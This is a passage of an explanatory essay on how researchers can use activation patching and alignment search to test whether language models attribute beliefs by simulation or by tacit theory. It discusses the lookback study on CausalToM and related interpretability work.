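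But suppose the speaker forgets what one of the names means. If a single state underlies her understanding of that name, she should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. If she learned 100 separate facts, she could stop understanding one of the ten and still understand the rest. Davies later turned this into a general definition, which Heal applied to her example of the spare heart. On this definition, a person tacitly knows a principle only if everything the principle explains has a common cause. In *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, Robins describes Davies's example of reading aloud. A person knows the rule for the letter "d" if one state is responsible for how she pronounces "dancer", "delusional" and every other word that starts with it.

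The same criterion applies to $\theta$ and $\varphi$. To find out whether one state causes both what the network concludes for itself and what it expects Sally to conclude, a researcher can change that state and see which answers change with it. The criterion doesn't settle whether to call the result simulation or tacit theory, since Heal used it to argue that a person who simulates *has* a tacit theory.

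Robins writes that Davies and Stone, in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*, tried to resist that conclusion by asking what the tacit knowledge is about. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and also believes "not B". He takes on these thoughts himself, uses a rule of logic to conclude A, and predicts that Yvonne believes A. Knowing how to follow that rule is different from knowing that people follow it, so Vincent's tacit knowledge is not about psychology.

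Robins replies that real predictions need more than this. Suppose Yvonne will go to the zoo if she thinks it's sunny. Vincent will mispredict what she does if he loses track of whether "it's sunny" is something she believes or something she wants. He therefore has to label the thoughts he is trying out as beliefs or desires, and those labels are psychological. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) accepts part of each position. It argues that the danger of simulation turning into tacit psychology is small for reasoning about facts but very great for reasoning about what to do, if every action requires both a belief and a desire.

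For work on networks, this is a good reason to ask what an agent will conclude instead of what she will do. Even then, some theory probably remains in the background. Robins cites Frank Jackson's *All that can be at issue in the theory-theory/simulation debate* (1999) among the works that make this point. For instance, a person who simulates someone else has to assume that the other person is like her. So although a test for a common cause can show how the middle step works, it can't show that mindreading is free of theory.

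### Shared weights prove very little

In a transformer, some sharing is automatic because each layer applies the same weights at every token position. The weights that process "the marble is in the" therefore also process "Sally thinks the marble is in the". This would be true of a network that used only a theory of mind, and of one that translated French at one position and added numbers at another. The interesting kind of sharing is narrower and requires the same attention heads, and the same units within the layers, to perform the computation in both cases, so that disturbing them disturbs both.

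The architecture can also prevent sharing. At each position, the vector passes through each layer only once, and attention at a given layer can read only the vectors that earlier positions had at that layer's input. Suppose a network uses layers 15 to 20 to compute where things are, but doesn't identify which events Sally saw until layer 24. It can't send that result back to layer 15. To use the result in the same pass to compute where Sally thinks things are, the network needs another copy of the procedure above layer 24, unless it does both computations that late.

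So a network might have a second copy because it has no other way to simulate. The second copy would count against simulation as Stich and Nichols define it, but it would be much weaker evidence against the idea that the network treats Sally's evidence as it treats its own. Having the network write out the intermediate step as text, as the SimToM prompts do, avoids this problem because the new tokens start again at the bottom layer.

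Perner's *Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* (1994) describes some agreement between simulation theorists and theory theorists that certain problems can only be solved by simulation and that others can't be solved by it at all. For the wide range of problems in between, whether people simulate is an empirical question. Perner suspected that they don't in the usual theory-of-mind tasks. If he is right, the standard false-belief story, in which an object is moved from a basket to a box, is a poor test for simulation, and the test stories need to require a less trivial inference.

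### Giving the reasoner a rule

We can change $\theta$ through the prompt. Suppose the prompt starts with an invented rule, "In this exercise, when two notes disagree, go by the earlier one," and a second version replaces "earlier" with "later". Both versions include a note that the keys are in the drawer and a later note that they are on the shelf.

The researcher first asks the network where the keys are, without mentioning anyone else's mind. She then looks for a location in the network where copying activations from the "later" prompt into the "earlier" one changes the answer from "drawer" to "shelf". Call what this location holds $r$. It is one part of the reasoner's state $\theta$.

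In the next story, Sally reads both notes, and the network is asked where she thinks the keys are. The rule doesn't mention her. The researcher runs the story under the "earlier" rule and copies in $r$ from a run under the "later" rule. If the network works out Sally's belief with its own reasoning, an original answer of "drawer" should change to "shelf". If it uses separate knowledge about how people deal with conflicting notes, the answer shouldn't change.

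Before swapping anything, she should check that the answer about Sally depends on the rule. If the answer is the same under both prompts, there may be no effect for the swap to transfer. If it depends on the rule, the swap shows whether the effect goes through the $r$ she found with first-person questions. The network might instead reread the rule separately when the question is about Sally.

A theory-theorist can still explain a change in the answer. Perhaps $r$ is in a general store of facts that any process can consult, and the network's theory includes the law that people follow the rules in force around them. Changing $r$ would then change a fact about Sally's situation. The researcher can make this explanation harder to defend by adding to the story that Sally has never heard of the exercise and always trusts the earlier note. The law would then no longer apply to her, so on the theory-theorist's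 account, copying in "later" should no longer affect the answer. If the answer still changes, the network is probably applying its own setting to her, as people do when they make egocentric errors. If it doesn't change, the result does little to distinguish the theories, since a good simulator would also adjust for what the story says about Sally.

### Moving first-person activations into Sally's story

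The researcher can also take activations from a story about "you", such as "You put the keys in the drawer and go out. Where do you think they are?" She copies the vector that carries "drawer" to the place where the network represents Sally's belief in the basket-and-box story. If the network works out Sally's belief by running its own reasoning on a pretend input, the answer should change to "drawer". If the network represents other people's beliefs in a special format that includes an agent and an attitude, as in Leslie's account, the vector should have no effect or garble the answer.

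A shared format for contents could also explain this result. A theory of mind still has to record *what* people believe, and we should expect a network to represent a drawer in the same way whoever is thinking about it. The answer "drawer" may therefore show only that the vectors for places are interchangeable. The researcher can check by copying the vector from a text in which the drawer is just an item on a shopping list. If that works equally well, the swap has only moved a word and is not evidence about reasoning.

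A better version of the test intervenes halfway through an inference. The question is which room the object is in. In the first-person story, the drawer is in the study. In Sally's story, the basket is in the hall, the box is in the kitchen, and a drawer that nobody uses is in the attic. Without intervention, the first-person run gives "study" and Sally's run gives "hall". If the researcher copies the halfway state, "drawer", into Sally's run, and the network continues reasoning from it with the facts of her story, it should answer "attic", which neither run produces on its own. This result is harder to dismiss as moving a word, because the network has to use a state from its first-person reasoning to finish the inference about Sally. Still, a theory-theorist could accept the result, because two copies of one procedure could use the same halfway states.

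The wording of the first-person question also matters, because Davies distinguishes imagining "I believe that the keys are in the drawer" from simply taking on the thought that they are there. Testing this distinction requires two source stories, one that asks "Where do you think the keys are?" and one that asks "Where are the keys?" If the halfway state from the story with the plain question also works in Sally's story, the network doesn't need a thought about believing to reason on Sally's behalf.

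### Breaking an inference

The closest match to the broken comparator is to damage the network's own reasoning and see whether the damage affects its predictions about someone else. A suitable target is Yvonne's inference that the keys are in the drawer, because they are either there or on the shelf and they aren't on the shelf. The researcher disables attention heads or units until the network often fails to draw this conclusion itself. Then she tells it that Yvonne has learned the same two facts and asks where Yvonne thinks the keys are. On the simulation account, the network should make the same mistake about Yvonne. If it uses a separate, undamaged copy of the reasoning for Yvonne, it should predict her belief correctly.

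Which puzzles the network fails is more informative than how many it fails. Suppose the test uses 100 puzzles that the intact network solves in both forms, so that none is too hard to begin with. After the damage, the network fails 30 when it reasons for itself and 30 when the question is about Yvonne. If the failures were unrelated, about nine puzzles would be in both sets, since 30% of 30 is nine. An overlap of 25 would point to a common cause.

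The damage has to impair the inference without changing the network's grasp of the facts. If the network came to treat "shelf" as another word for "drawer", it would make mistakes about Yvonne whether it used simulation or a theory, because both need the same facts. A theory-theorist can also say that applying any theory takes logic, so a fault in the network's logic will impair its theory of mind too. To test this reply, the researcher can ask questions about Yvonne that don't involve "or", such as where she thinks an object is after someone moves it without her seeing. If the network still answers these correctly, the theory-theorist has to say that its law about people who reason with "or" uses the same machinery as the network's own reasoning with "or". That comes close to what Stich and Nichols were prepared to count as simulation.

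Stich and Nichols had used a natural version of this test *against* simulation in 1992. An engineer can put a model plane in a wind tunnel and find out what the real one will do, even if she doesn't know why it does it. Someone who uses her own decision-making as a model of other people's should likewise predict the quirks of their decisions without knowing about those quirks, whereas someone who uses a theory can predict only the quirks the theory contains. Stich and Nichols called predictions "cognitively penetrable" if they depend on what the predictor knows about how minds work.

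In one of Stich and Nichols's examples, shoppers compared several identical garments laid out in a row and chose the best. They strongly preferred the ones furthest to the right. Few people who haven't heard of the experiment expect this, although they can easily imagine being there. Stich and Nichols concluded that people predict such choices with an incomplete theory.

They also describe an experiment with two children who both see that a box contains only chocolate nuts. An adult then tells one of them that a sweet from the box has been put into a bag. Four-year-olds infer for themselves what is in the bag, but when the other child has had exactly the same information, most of them say that she doesn't know. They don't make the inference on her behalf, even though they have what they need to do so.

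In 1996 Heal replied that cognitive penetrability doesn't settle which theory is right, and she suggested that simulation covers only rational processes. Preferring whatever is on the right is hardly rational, so on her view the shoppers are not a counterexample. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), Stich and Nichols called this restriction unprincipled and still wanted an explanation of the experiments. But they conceded the main point. A year later they wrote that both sides now agreed that penetrability doesn't help in choosing between mechanisms, because what people know can also affect the kind of mechanism simulationists propose.

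The same caution applies to a damaged network. It might get Yvonne right because it never passed her puzzle to the damaged part, perhaps because something in the story marked her as different. There is no good way to check this in people, because nobody can say whether imagining a row of nightgowns gives the mind the same input as standing in front of one. In a network, the researcher can compare what enters the damaged part in the two runs. If the inputs match and the network still gets Yvonne right, some other part must be producing her inference, which is strong evidence against the simulation account of that inference. Using a sound inference like Yvonne's also satisfies Heal's restriction.

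### Scoring only where the models disagree

Even when two models make different predictions, an ordinary IIA can hide the difference. Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs of stories, two rival models make the same prediction on 80 of them, and the network implements the first model exactly. The first model scores 100%. The rival scores 80%, because it is right on every pair where the models agree and wrong on the other 20, the discriminating pairs. The 80% alone would look like a decent partial match.

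More generally, if $d$ is the share of discriminating pairs, then

$$
|\mathrm{IIA}_1 - \mathrm{IIA}_2| \le d,
$$

because the two models get the same result on every other pair. With five discriminating pairs in 100, a completely wrong model can never be more than five points behind.

Noise makes the overall scores even harder to interpret. Suppose the network follows the first model on only 90% of pairs, with the exceptions spread evenly. The first model then scores 90%, and the rival scores between 72% and 74%, depending on whether the exceptions match its predictions. On the discriminating pairs alone, the first model scores 90% and the rival at most 10%.

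The number of pairs that separate two models depends on how the researcher builds the stories. With four different places, as in the worked example, every pair separates a stored belief from a pointer. If every story uses the same basket and box in random order, the two predict the same outcome whenever both stories have the same order, which happens half the time. The access rule and the divergence signal predict different outcomes only when some agent learns of a move without seeing it. For a swap of $B$, simulation and a separate copy of the same reasoning have $d = 0$, so their scores will be identical however many pairs the researcher tests.

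For a given pair, each rival model should also predict that the intervention changes the network's answer. Copying a divergence signal should leave the answer unchanged in two of the four combinations of who saw the move, so if all four are equally common, an irrelevant location will score 50%, like the idle variable in the equality circuit. The researcher can avoid this by scoring only the pairs where the rivals' predictions differ from each other and from the network's answer without the intervention.

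## Building story pairs and locating the variables: the lookback study

The pair of stories about Sally and John was a hypothetical example. To run such a test on a real network, a researcher needs stories whose questions the network already answers correctly, a guess about where each variable is, and a way to swap one variable without disturbing the others. The fullest worked example for beliefs is the study by Prakash and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. It mainly examines Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open-weight model that Meta released in 2024.

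### Stories that can be changed one piece at a time

An interchange intervention needs a second story that differs from the first in a known way. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks don't supply one, because their designers only wanted to score answers. Prakash and colleagues looked for a dataset that models could solve reliably and that paired each story with several counterfactuals. Only BigToM met both requirements, and even there a small change can make a story incoherent. In one story, opening a gate releases a flood of water, and the rest makes no sense if the gate stays closed.

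Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote their own dataset, CausalToM, with very plain stories. In one, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup. Every story has two characters, two objects and two states (here the drinks), taken from lists of 103, 21 and 23. Researchers can change any of these without changing the others. Three of the four templates also include a statement of who can see whom, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Without one, Bob knows only about the bottle and Carla only about the cup, so the right answer is "unknown" if the question is about Bob and the cup or Carla and the bottle.

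Nobody in these stories has a false belief. Someone fills each container once and the contents never change, so a character either knows what is inside or doesn't. The paper's conclusion mentions "partial knowledge and false beliefs", but false beliefs appear only in BigToM, which served as a check.

The prompt also tells the model how beliefs form. One of its six instructions begins, "A character's belief is formed only when they perform an action themselves", and then adds actions the character can observe. Another tells the model to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

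Prakash and colleagues first tested 15 models on the questions, and only three got more than 80% right both with and without visibility sentences. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92% with them and 95% without. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 9% and 35%, so it would have been of little use for studying how a model produces right answers. Each swapping experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly. This restriction is sensible, but the results describe the model's successes, and its mistakes could have a different cause.

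### The high-level model, line by line

The first lines of the high-level model assign every character, object and state an ordering ID, which is its place in the order of appearance among others of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get 2.

The remaining lines use these numbers in what Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. In a transformer, a token in the story holds a piece of information, the *payload*, and a number that labels it, the *address*. A later token holds a copy of that number, the *pointer*. An attention head compares the pointer with the addresses, attends to the token where they match best, and copies the payload from there. It makes sense for a network to learn this because it reads the story before the question, so it can label information as it reads and retrieve what the question requires later.

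The *binding lookback* comes first. Each drink has an address made of two numbers, one for the character who poured it and one for the container. The address of the beer is (1, 1) and that of the coffee is (2, 2). The payload is the drink's own ordering ID. A question about character $i$ and object $j$ supplies the pointer $(i, j)$, and a match returns a number $K$:

$$
K = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (i,j) = (1,1) \\ 2 & \text{if } (i,j) = (2,2), \end{cases}
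\qquad \text{answer} = s_K .
$$

The second equation is the *answer lookback*, which uses $K$ as a new pointer and fetches the drink with that number, $s_K$. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the pointer (2, 2) matches the coffee's address, so $K$ is 2 and the answer is "coffee". $K$ is the same kind of variable as the pointer in the explicit-belief model.

If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is (1, 2), which matches neither address. The published pseudocode describes how the network finds a drink that the character knows about, but not how it arrives at "unknown" in this case.

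### Tea, coffee and beer

Prakash and colleagues tested the last step first because it is the easiest to check. The original story is the one above, with the question about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the counterfactual story, Carla and her cup come first, Bob and his bottle come second, and the drinks are new. The question is the same, but Carla's cup contains tea.

The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the patch replaces the vector at the colon. If that vector holds the drink, the new answer should be "tea". If it holds $K$, the patch sets $K$ to 1, because Carla's drink came first in the counterfactual story. The first drink in the original story is Bob's, so the model should answer "beer", although Carla doesn't have beer in either story.

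Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently produce "beer", while patches after layer 56 produce "tea" in all 80 pairs. So the network holds a pointer at the colon for nearly 20 layers and then replaces it with the content.

The "beer" result is strong evidence for some kind of pointer, but it doesn't show which. The first character always goes with the first container and the first drink, so the pair $(i, j)$ arrives from the counterfactual run as (1, 1), which also leads to beer. To separate $K$ from $(i, j)$, a researcher could use a counterfactual story in which Bob fills both containers and the question is about the second. There $K$ is 2 but the pair is (1, 2). Copied into the original story, $K$ should produce "coffee" and the pair should produce "unknown". (The original question should then be the one about Bob's bottle, so that both predictions differ from the unpatched answer.)

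### Finding the addresses

The next experiment tests whether the addresses are at the drink tokens. The counterfactual has the same two sentences as the original, in the opposite order. Prakash and colleagues replace the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the counterfactual run. Because each vector comes from the same word, only information about order can change. "Beer" now has the address (2, 2), which matches the question about Carla, so the model should answer "beer". It does so most reliably when the vectors are replaced at layers 33 to 38.

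The answer lookback doesn't happen until layers 52 to 56, and it has to find the drink by its number, so swapping the numbers at layer 45 should also produce "beer". It is unexplained why the effect is strongest much earlier.

Further back, the ordering IDs of the characters and containers should start out at the tokens that name them. Swapping the IDs there has no visible effect by itself, because the drinks' addresses and the question's pointer both come from these tokens, so they change together and still match. To break the match, Prakash and colleagues froze the drink tokens, holding their vectors at the values from the original run. The addresses then stayed the same while the pointer changed, and the model answered "beer" for patches at layers 20 to 34.

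Without the freeze, a researcher would have concluded that these tokens don't matter. The same mistake is possible whenever one source supplies both sides of a comparison.

### Adding what the characters can see

If Bob can observe Carla, he knows that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the network handles this with a third lookback. The sentence about who can see whom receives a *visibility ID*. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another moves to later tokens as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the network retrieves information about the character being watched.

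In these experiments, the character can't see the other character in the original story but can in the counterfactual, so a successful patch changes the model's answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the visibility sentence works at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and the answer prompt works after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch works alone. Prakash and colleagues attribute this gap to a mismatch between the address and the pointer, because each patch changes only one of them. When they patched both places together, the patch worked at every layer from 10 onwards.

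I don't think the two-site patch adds much, because the two sites together include everything after the story. If the two prompts are the same up to that point, patching all the later tokens at one layer recreates the counterfactual run, so the patch will succeed whatever the mechanism is. The gap is more informative. A lookback would explain it, but so would several attention heads at different layers that each carry over part of the information.

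What the payload contains is also uncertain. Accuracy fell when Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, so they suggested that the payload is the ordering ID of the character being watched. With only two characters, this is hard to distinguish from a simple signal that Bob knows about the other container. Adding a third character would help separate these explanations, but none of the three models could reliably answer visibility questions about three characters.

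### Other models and other stories

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct showed the same pattern of results on the same 80-pair experiments, but these experiments swapped only whole vectors, to limit the computation required. Qwen also showed the same pattern on stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, as long as no character could see another.

The BigToM check used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and covered fewer steps. In one pair, the original answer is "almond milk", the second state in its story, and the counterfactual answer is "thrilling plot", the first state in a completely unrelated one. Copying the pointer changes "almond milk" to "oat milk", the first state in the original story. The layers are close to those for CausalToM:

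| Patch | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, new answer is the original story's other state | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token, new answer is the counterfactual story's state | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question and answer prompt only | after 31 | after 26 |

But the part of the vector that holds the pointer differs significantly between the two datasets. This means the network represents "the first one" in at least two ways, so a part of the vector found with restaurant stories may do nothing in other stories. Prakash and colleagues leave this difference for future work.

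### How much of the vector to swap

The simplest choice is the whole vector, which is best for finding out where to look. It needs no training, so the researcher can't fit it to the result she wants. But it moves everything at that position, which is why the "beer" result couldn't separate $K$ from $(i, j)$.

To swap only part of a vector, let $h_o$ be the vector from the original run and $h_c$ the one from the counterfactual run. The new vector is

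$$
h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W)\, h_o ,
$$

where $W$ keeps only the chosen directions and $I - W$ keeps everything else. The methods differ in how they choose $W$.

Prakash and colleagues used a mask over singular vectors. They collected the vectors at one location from 500 stories and computed their singular vectors, a set of perpendicular directions that describe how those 500 vectors vary. They then trained a number between 0 and 1 for each direction, rewarding values that made the high-level model's predicted answer more likely after the swap and penalizing values that kept many directions. After training, they rounded each number to 0 or 1. They trained the mask on 80 pairs and checked it on another 80. On the tea and beer predictions, swapping only the chosen directions worked as well as swapping the whole vector.

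A mask can select only directions from its list. If the variable lies between two listed directions, the mask has to include both, along with anything else they encode. The list also depends on the 500 stories, which may be one reason the BigToM directions were different.

Distributed alignment search isn't limited to a list. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* explains why this matters with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

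$$
h_1 = x_1 \cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ .
$$

The output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose the original input is (0, 1) and the counterfactual input is (1, 1). Replacing the first input with its counterfactual value should give "true", since both inputs are then 1. But if we copy only $h_1$, the hidden units are 0.60 and 0.94, their sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with its counterfactual value and rotate back, the units are 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the output is "true". Using the first test, we would have rejected a correct high-level model because we assumed that each variable has its own hidden unit.

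In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it. The researcher chooses a location and the number of dimensions to swap, and starts from an arbitrary rotation. For each training pair, a program rotates both vectors, swaps the chosen dimensions, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the high-level model's prediction. The network's weights don't change. The final score is computed on pairs not used in training.

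Choosing the number of dimensions takes trial and error. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a later version, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, learns that number too. A good score is also less impressive when the search has more freedom.

Even with a perfect score, a researcher can be wrong about what they have found. *Finding Alignments* describes a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word. The search found a part of the vector that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal", and its IIA was 100%. But that part consisted of two smaller parts, each of which identified just one of the words. Similarly, a part that seems to hold "Bob believes the bottle contains beer" could just be a list of Bob, the bottle and the beer.

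Partial swaps also combine two runs in one vector, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that the mixture may be unlike anything the network normally produces. Checking how unusual the vector looks isn't enough, because in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), on a task about gender, swaps that succeeded through the wrong pathway produced vectors closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

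The finest-grained option is to patch a single attention head. Patching one head rarely changes the answer, so researchers usually measure how far it shifts the balance between two answers, as Sahin and colleagues did for each of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. However, different heads may implement the same mechanism. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how CodeLlama-13B handles an initial description ("the peach is in Box 1") and an instruction ("Put the watch into Box 1"). The heads that tie an object to its box were mostly different in the two cases, but they functioned similarly when the researchers exchanged their outputs. The two procedures also used interchangeable parts of the residual stream to pass on the object's position.

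### Which tokens to patch

Prakash and colleagues began with a coarse map of layers and positions, which let them choose a site for each variable. A researcher who skips that step and patches only the most obvious word can miss the variable.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give an example with prompts that do contain a false belief: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used distributed alignment search to find the part of the vector that controls the model's answer about Anna's belief. At the site that holds the colour, swapping this part changed answers about reality roughly nine-tenths as strongly as it changed answers about Anna's belief. Someone who looked only there would conclude that the network doesn't separate belief from reality. In one model, a probe at the same tokens could distinguish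 them perfectly, so the information was present, but the part that controlled the answer didn't depend on it.

The separation appeared at the last token of the question. Steele and colleagues replaced a small part of the vector there with the same part from a prompt about someone's belief concerning another object, in another colour. The model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and it never gave the colour from the other prompt. As with "beer", the swap had moved an instruction about which answer to fetch. When they removed this part during ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief fell from 96% to zero, which shows that the network also relies on it when nothing is swapped.

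### When the model reasons in writing first

In all these experiments, the model answers immediately after the question. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so a patch can affect the answer through attention, as before, or by changing the reasoning the model writes.

If the researcher patches the story but keeps the old reasoning, that reasoning may already include "Carla filled the cup with coffee". The model can then copy the answer from it, and the patch will seem to have failed. If the model writes its reasoning again, the length and wording will probably change, so the tokens won't line up with those of the other run. Patching the last token doesn't solve the problem either, because a pointer there may lead to a word in the reasoning. The patch would then show only how the model reads its own conclusion.

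Several studies from 2026 patch models that reason in writing, though none is about beliefs. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) saves the vectors at every token of a written solution to a maths problem. It then inserts them, one at a time, at the last token of a run in which the model has to answer immediately. This method avoids the need to line up two texts. It can show that a vector contains enough to produce the answer, but not that the model used the vector that way while writing.

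*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches attention heads one reasoning step after another on 32 word problems. Its controls are random activations and activations from a different problem. Activations from a different problem still helped, so part of the benefit did not depend on the particular solution. A study of beliefs would need the same control, using activations from reasoning about an unrelated character.

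The effects can also be small and scattered. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) asked two small reasoning models whether the author of a text was in the wrong. Patching the question along with filler tokens, such as line breaks, closed only 16% and 19% of the gap to the counterfactual output, though this was still clearly more than patching random tokens did.

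In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the variable was the digit carried from one column to the next in four-digit arithmetic. Boundless Distributed Alignment Search used 1,024 training pairs and selected about half of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the exact predicted answer once in one version of the model and eight times in another. This failure is hard to interpret because the search may have tried the wrong layers, or the model may recompute the carry from digits it has already written.

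For the restaurant story, I would stop the reasoning just before it first names a drink, patch there, and score the next drink the model writes. At that point, the model has no earlier conclusion to copy. If it has already written "Carla filled the cup herself, so she knows what's in it", part of the high-level causal model is in the text, and the researcher can edit that sentence instead of the activations.

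It isn't clear how much models rely on their written reasoning to answer theory-of-mind questions. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* suggests that this reasoning may give important insights into how models reach their answers. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that failures were more common when the reasoning was long. In those cases, the model may not use the written reasoning to work out what someone believes.

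### Belief, or binding in general?

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the lookback study gives fairly clear answers to the three questions that theory-theory left open. The variable at the end of the prompt holds a pointer before it holds content, it concerns only the character in the question, and the network fills it when it reaches the question. While reading the story, the network prepares a set of labels that mark who did what to which container.

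This doesn't favour theory-theory over its rivals, though. No character has a false belief, so the network needs only a simple access rule that gives the container's contents if the character filled it or saw someone fill it, and "unknown" otherwise. Whenever a character has a belief, it matches reality, so the network could copy its own representation of the world. Because the prompt states the rule for forming beliefs, the experiments can't show that the network had such a rule of its own. Prakash and colleagues could test this by removing the instruction or replacing it with an unusual one, such as that characters learn only what they are told.

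More seriously, nothing in the equations for $K$ is about belief. They would apply just as well to the question "What did Carla put in the cup?" They describe *binding*, the way a network keeps track of which things in a text belong together. Prakash and colleagues credit ordering IDs to a 2024 study by Dai and colleagues on how models tie objects to their attributes, and they say the lookback plays a foundational role in reasoning about any text.

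*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports the same mechanism in a study of binding that used texts without any beliefs, such as "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", followed by "Who loves pie?" However, pointers based on order were reliable only in short lists. With 20 pairs or triples, order accounted for only about 20% of one small model's answers about the middle of the list. The model also used two other kinds of pointer, one that finds the answer through an item grouped with it and one that leads directly to the answer word. A causal model that combined all three matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for order alone. The restaurant stories have only two or three drinks, and order works best in lists that short, so the high-level model of Prakash and colleagues will probably need additions for longer stories.

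False-belief stories also need change, which CausalToM leaves out. Tang and colleagues studied boxes whose contents change. At the end of the text, their probes for CodeLlama-13B identified the contents of the box in the question with nearly 90% accuracy, but accuracy stayed below 30% for the contents of all the boxes at once. They concluded that the model gathers the information it needs when the question comes, rather than updating a representation of the world as it processes the text. If so, it probably doesn't keep an up-to-date representation of Sally's beliefs either.

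BigToM includes changes and false beliefs, but its stories normally give the old state first and the new state second, so "fetch the first" gives the same answer as "fetch the outdated one". Sahin and colleagues, who studied one of the same models, think their pointer encodes whether the answer is the old or the current state, rather than its position. Stories that mention the new state before the old one ("The milk is almond now, but it was oat this morning") would distinguish these two possibilities.

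The visibility lookback is the best candidate for something specific to minds, because it is the only one in which one character's knowledge depends on what another does. But it too could be ordinary binding. The sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" might just make the network treat Carla's drink as if it were also Bob's. A researcher could test this by writing a matching story about two lists, in which "Bob's list copies every entry on Carla's list", and patching in the visibility ID from the restaurant story. If the model then names an item from Carla's list when the question is about Bob's, the visibility ID is a general signal for sharing information. If the swap works between stories about people seeing things but has no effect on the lists, at least one step in the network is specific to what people can know.

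## Studies that test simulation and belief-specific machinery

Aoki and Kawahara (2025) set out to test simulation theory in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, whereas Prakash and colleagues didn't set out to choose between theories of mindreading. Aoki and Kawahara reasoned that if a language model works out what someone believes by taking that person's place, then its activations while it reads about that person should contain the activations it would have if it were in the same situation.

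### From Noor to "you"

The stories come from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While Noor is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor doesn't see the swap. The model has to choose between two sentences, labelled a and b. In one, Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, and in the other, she believes it contains almond milk.

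Aoki and Kawahara used GPT-4o mini to rewrite each story in two ways. For Noor's story, the first version begins "You are working as a barista", leaves out the two sentences about the swap, and asks what you believe is in the pitcher. This is the simulation model's pretend input, written in the second person. The second version keeps the swap and adds that you see it happen, so it is the pretend input for the case where Noor sees the swap.

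They ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which both have 80 layers, and saved the residual stream at the last token. Let $x$ be the vector for Noor's false-belief story, $y$ the vector for the "you" story without the swap, and $y^*$ the vector for the "you" story with it. For $y$ and $y^*$ they averaged over both orders of the answer options, which removes information about the letters a and b. Then they used ridge regression to find a linear map $W$ from Noor's vectors to the matching "you" vectors:

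$$
W = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .
$$

The second term keeps the entries of $W$ small. With $W$ fixed, they looked for an edited version of Noor's vector:

$$
\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \lVert W \tilde{x} - y^* \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert^2 .
$$

The first term pulls the edited vector $\tilde{x}$ towards one that the map would turn into $y^*$, the case where "you" saw the swap. The second term keeps $\tilde{x}$ close to the original vector $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The edited vector then replaces $x$, and the remaining layers run. If the model uses the first-person representation to answer questions about Noor, its answer should switch from oat milk to almond milk.

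This differs from an interchange intervention because the new vector is the solution to an optimization problem, and the network may never produce anything like it on a real story. Aoki and Kawahara describe simulation theory as two steps, taking a perspective and then attributing the result, and predict which way the answer should change. They do not write the theory down as a causal model with variables to swap.

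Their control repeats the edit with $y$ as the target instead of $y^*$. That edit shouldn't change the answer, so any flips it causes come from errors in the map. They subtract these from the flips under the real edit to get a net flip rate, which would be 1 if the results matched the prediction perfectly.

The highest net flip rate was 0.23 in Llama and 0.20 in Qwen, both at layer 75. Llama had answered 198 of the 200 false-belief stories correctly and Qwen 196, and Aoki and Kawahara kept a fifth of the correctly answered stories for testing. With about 40 test stories per model, these rates equal a net of about nine flipped stories in Llama and eight in Qwen.

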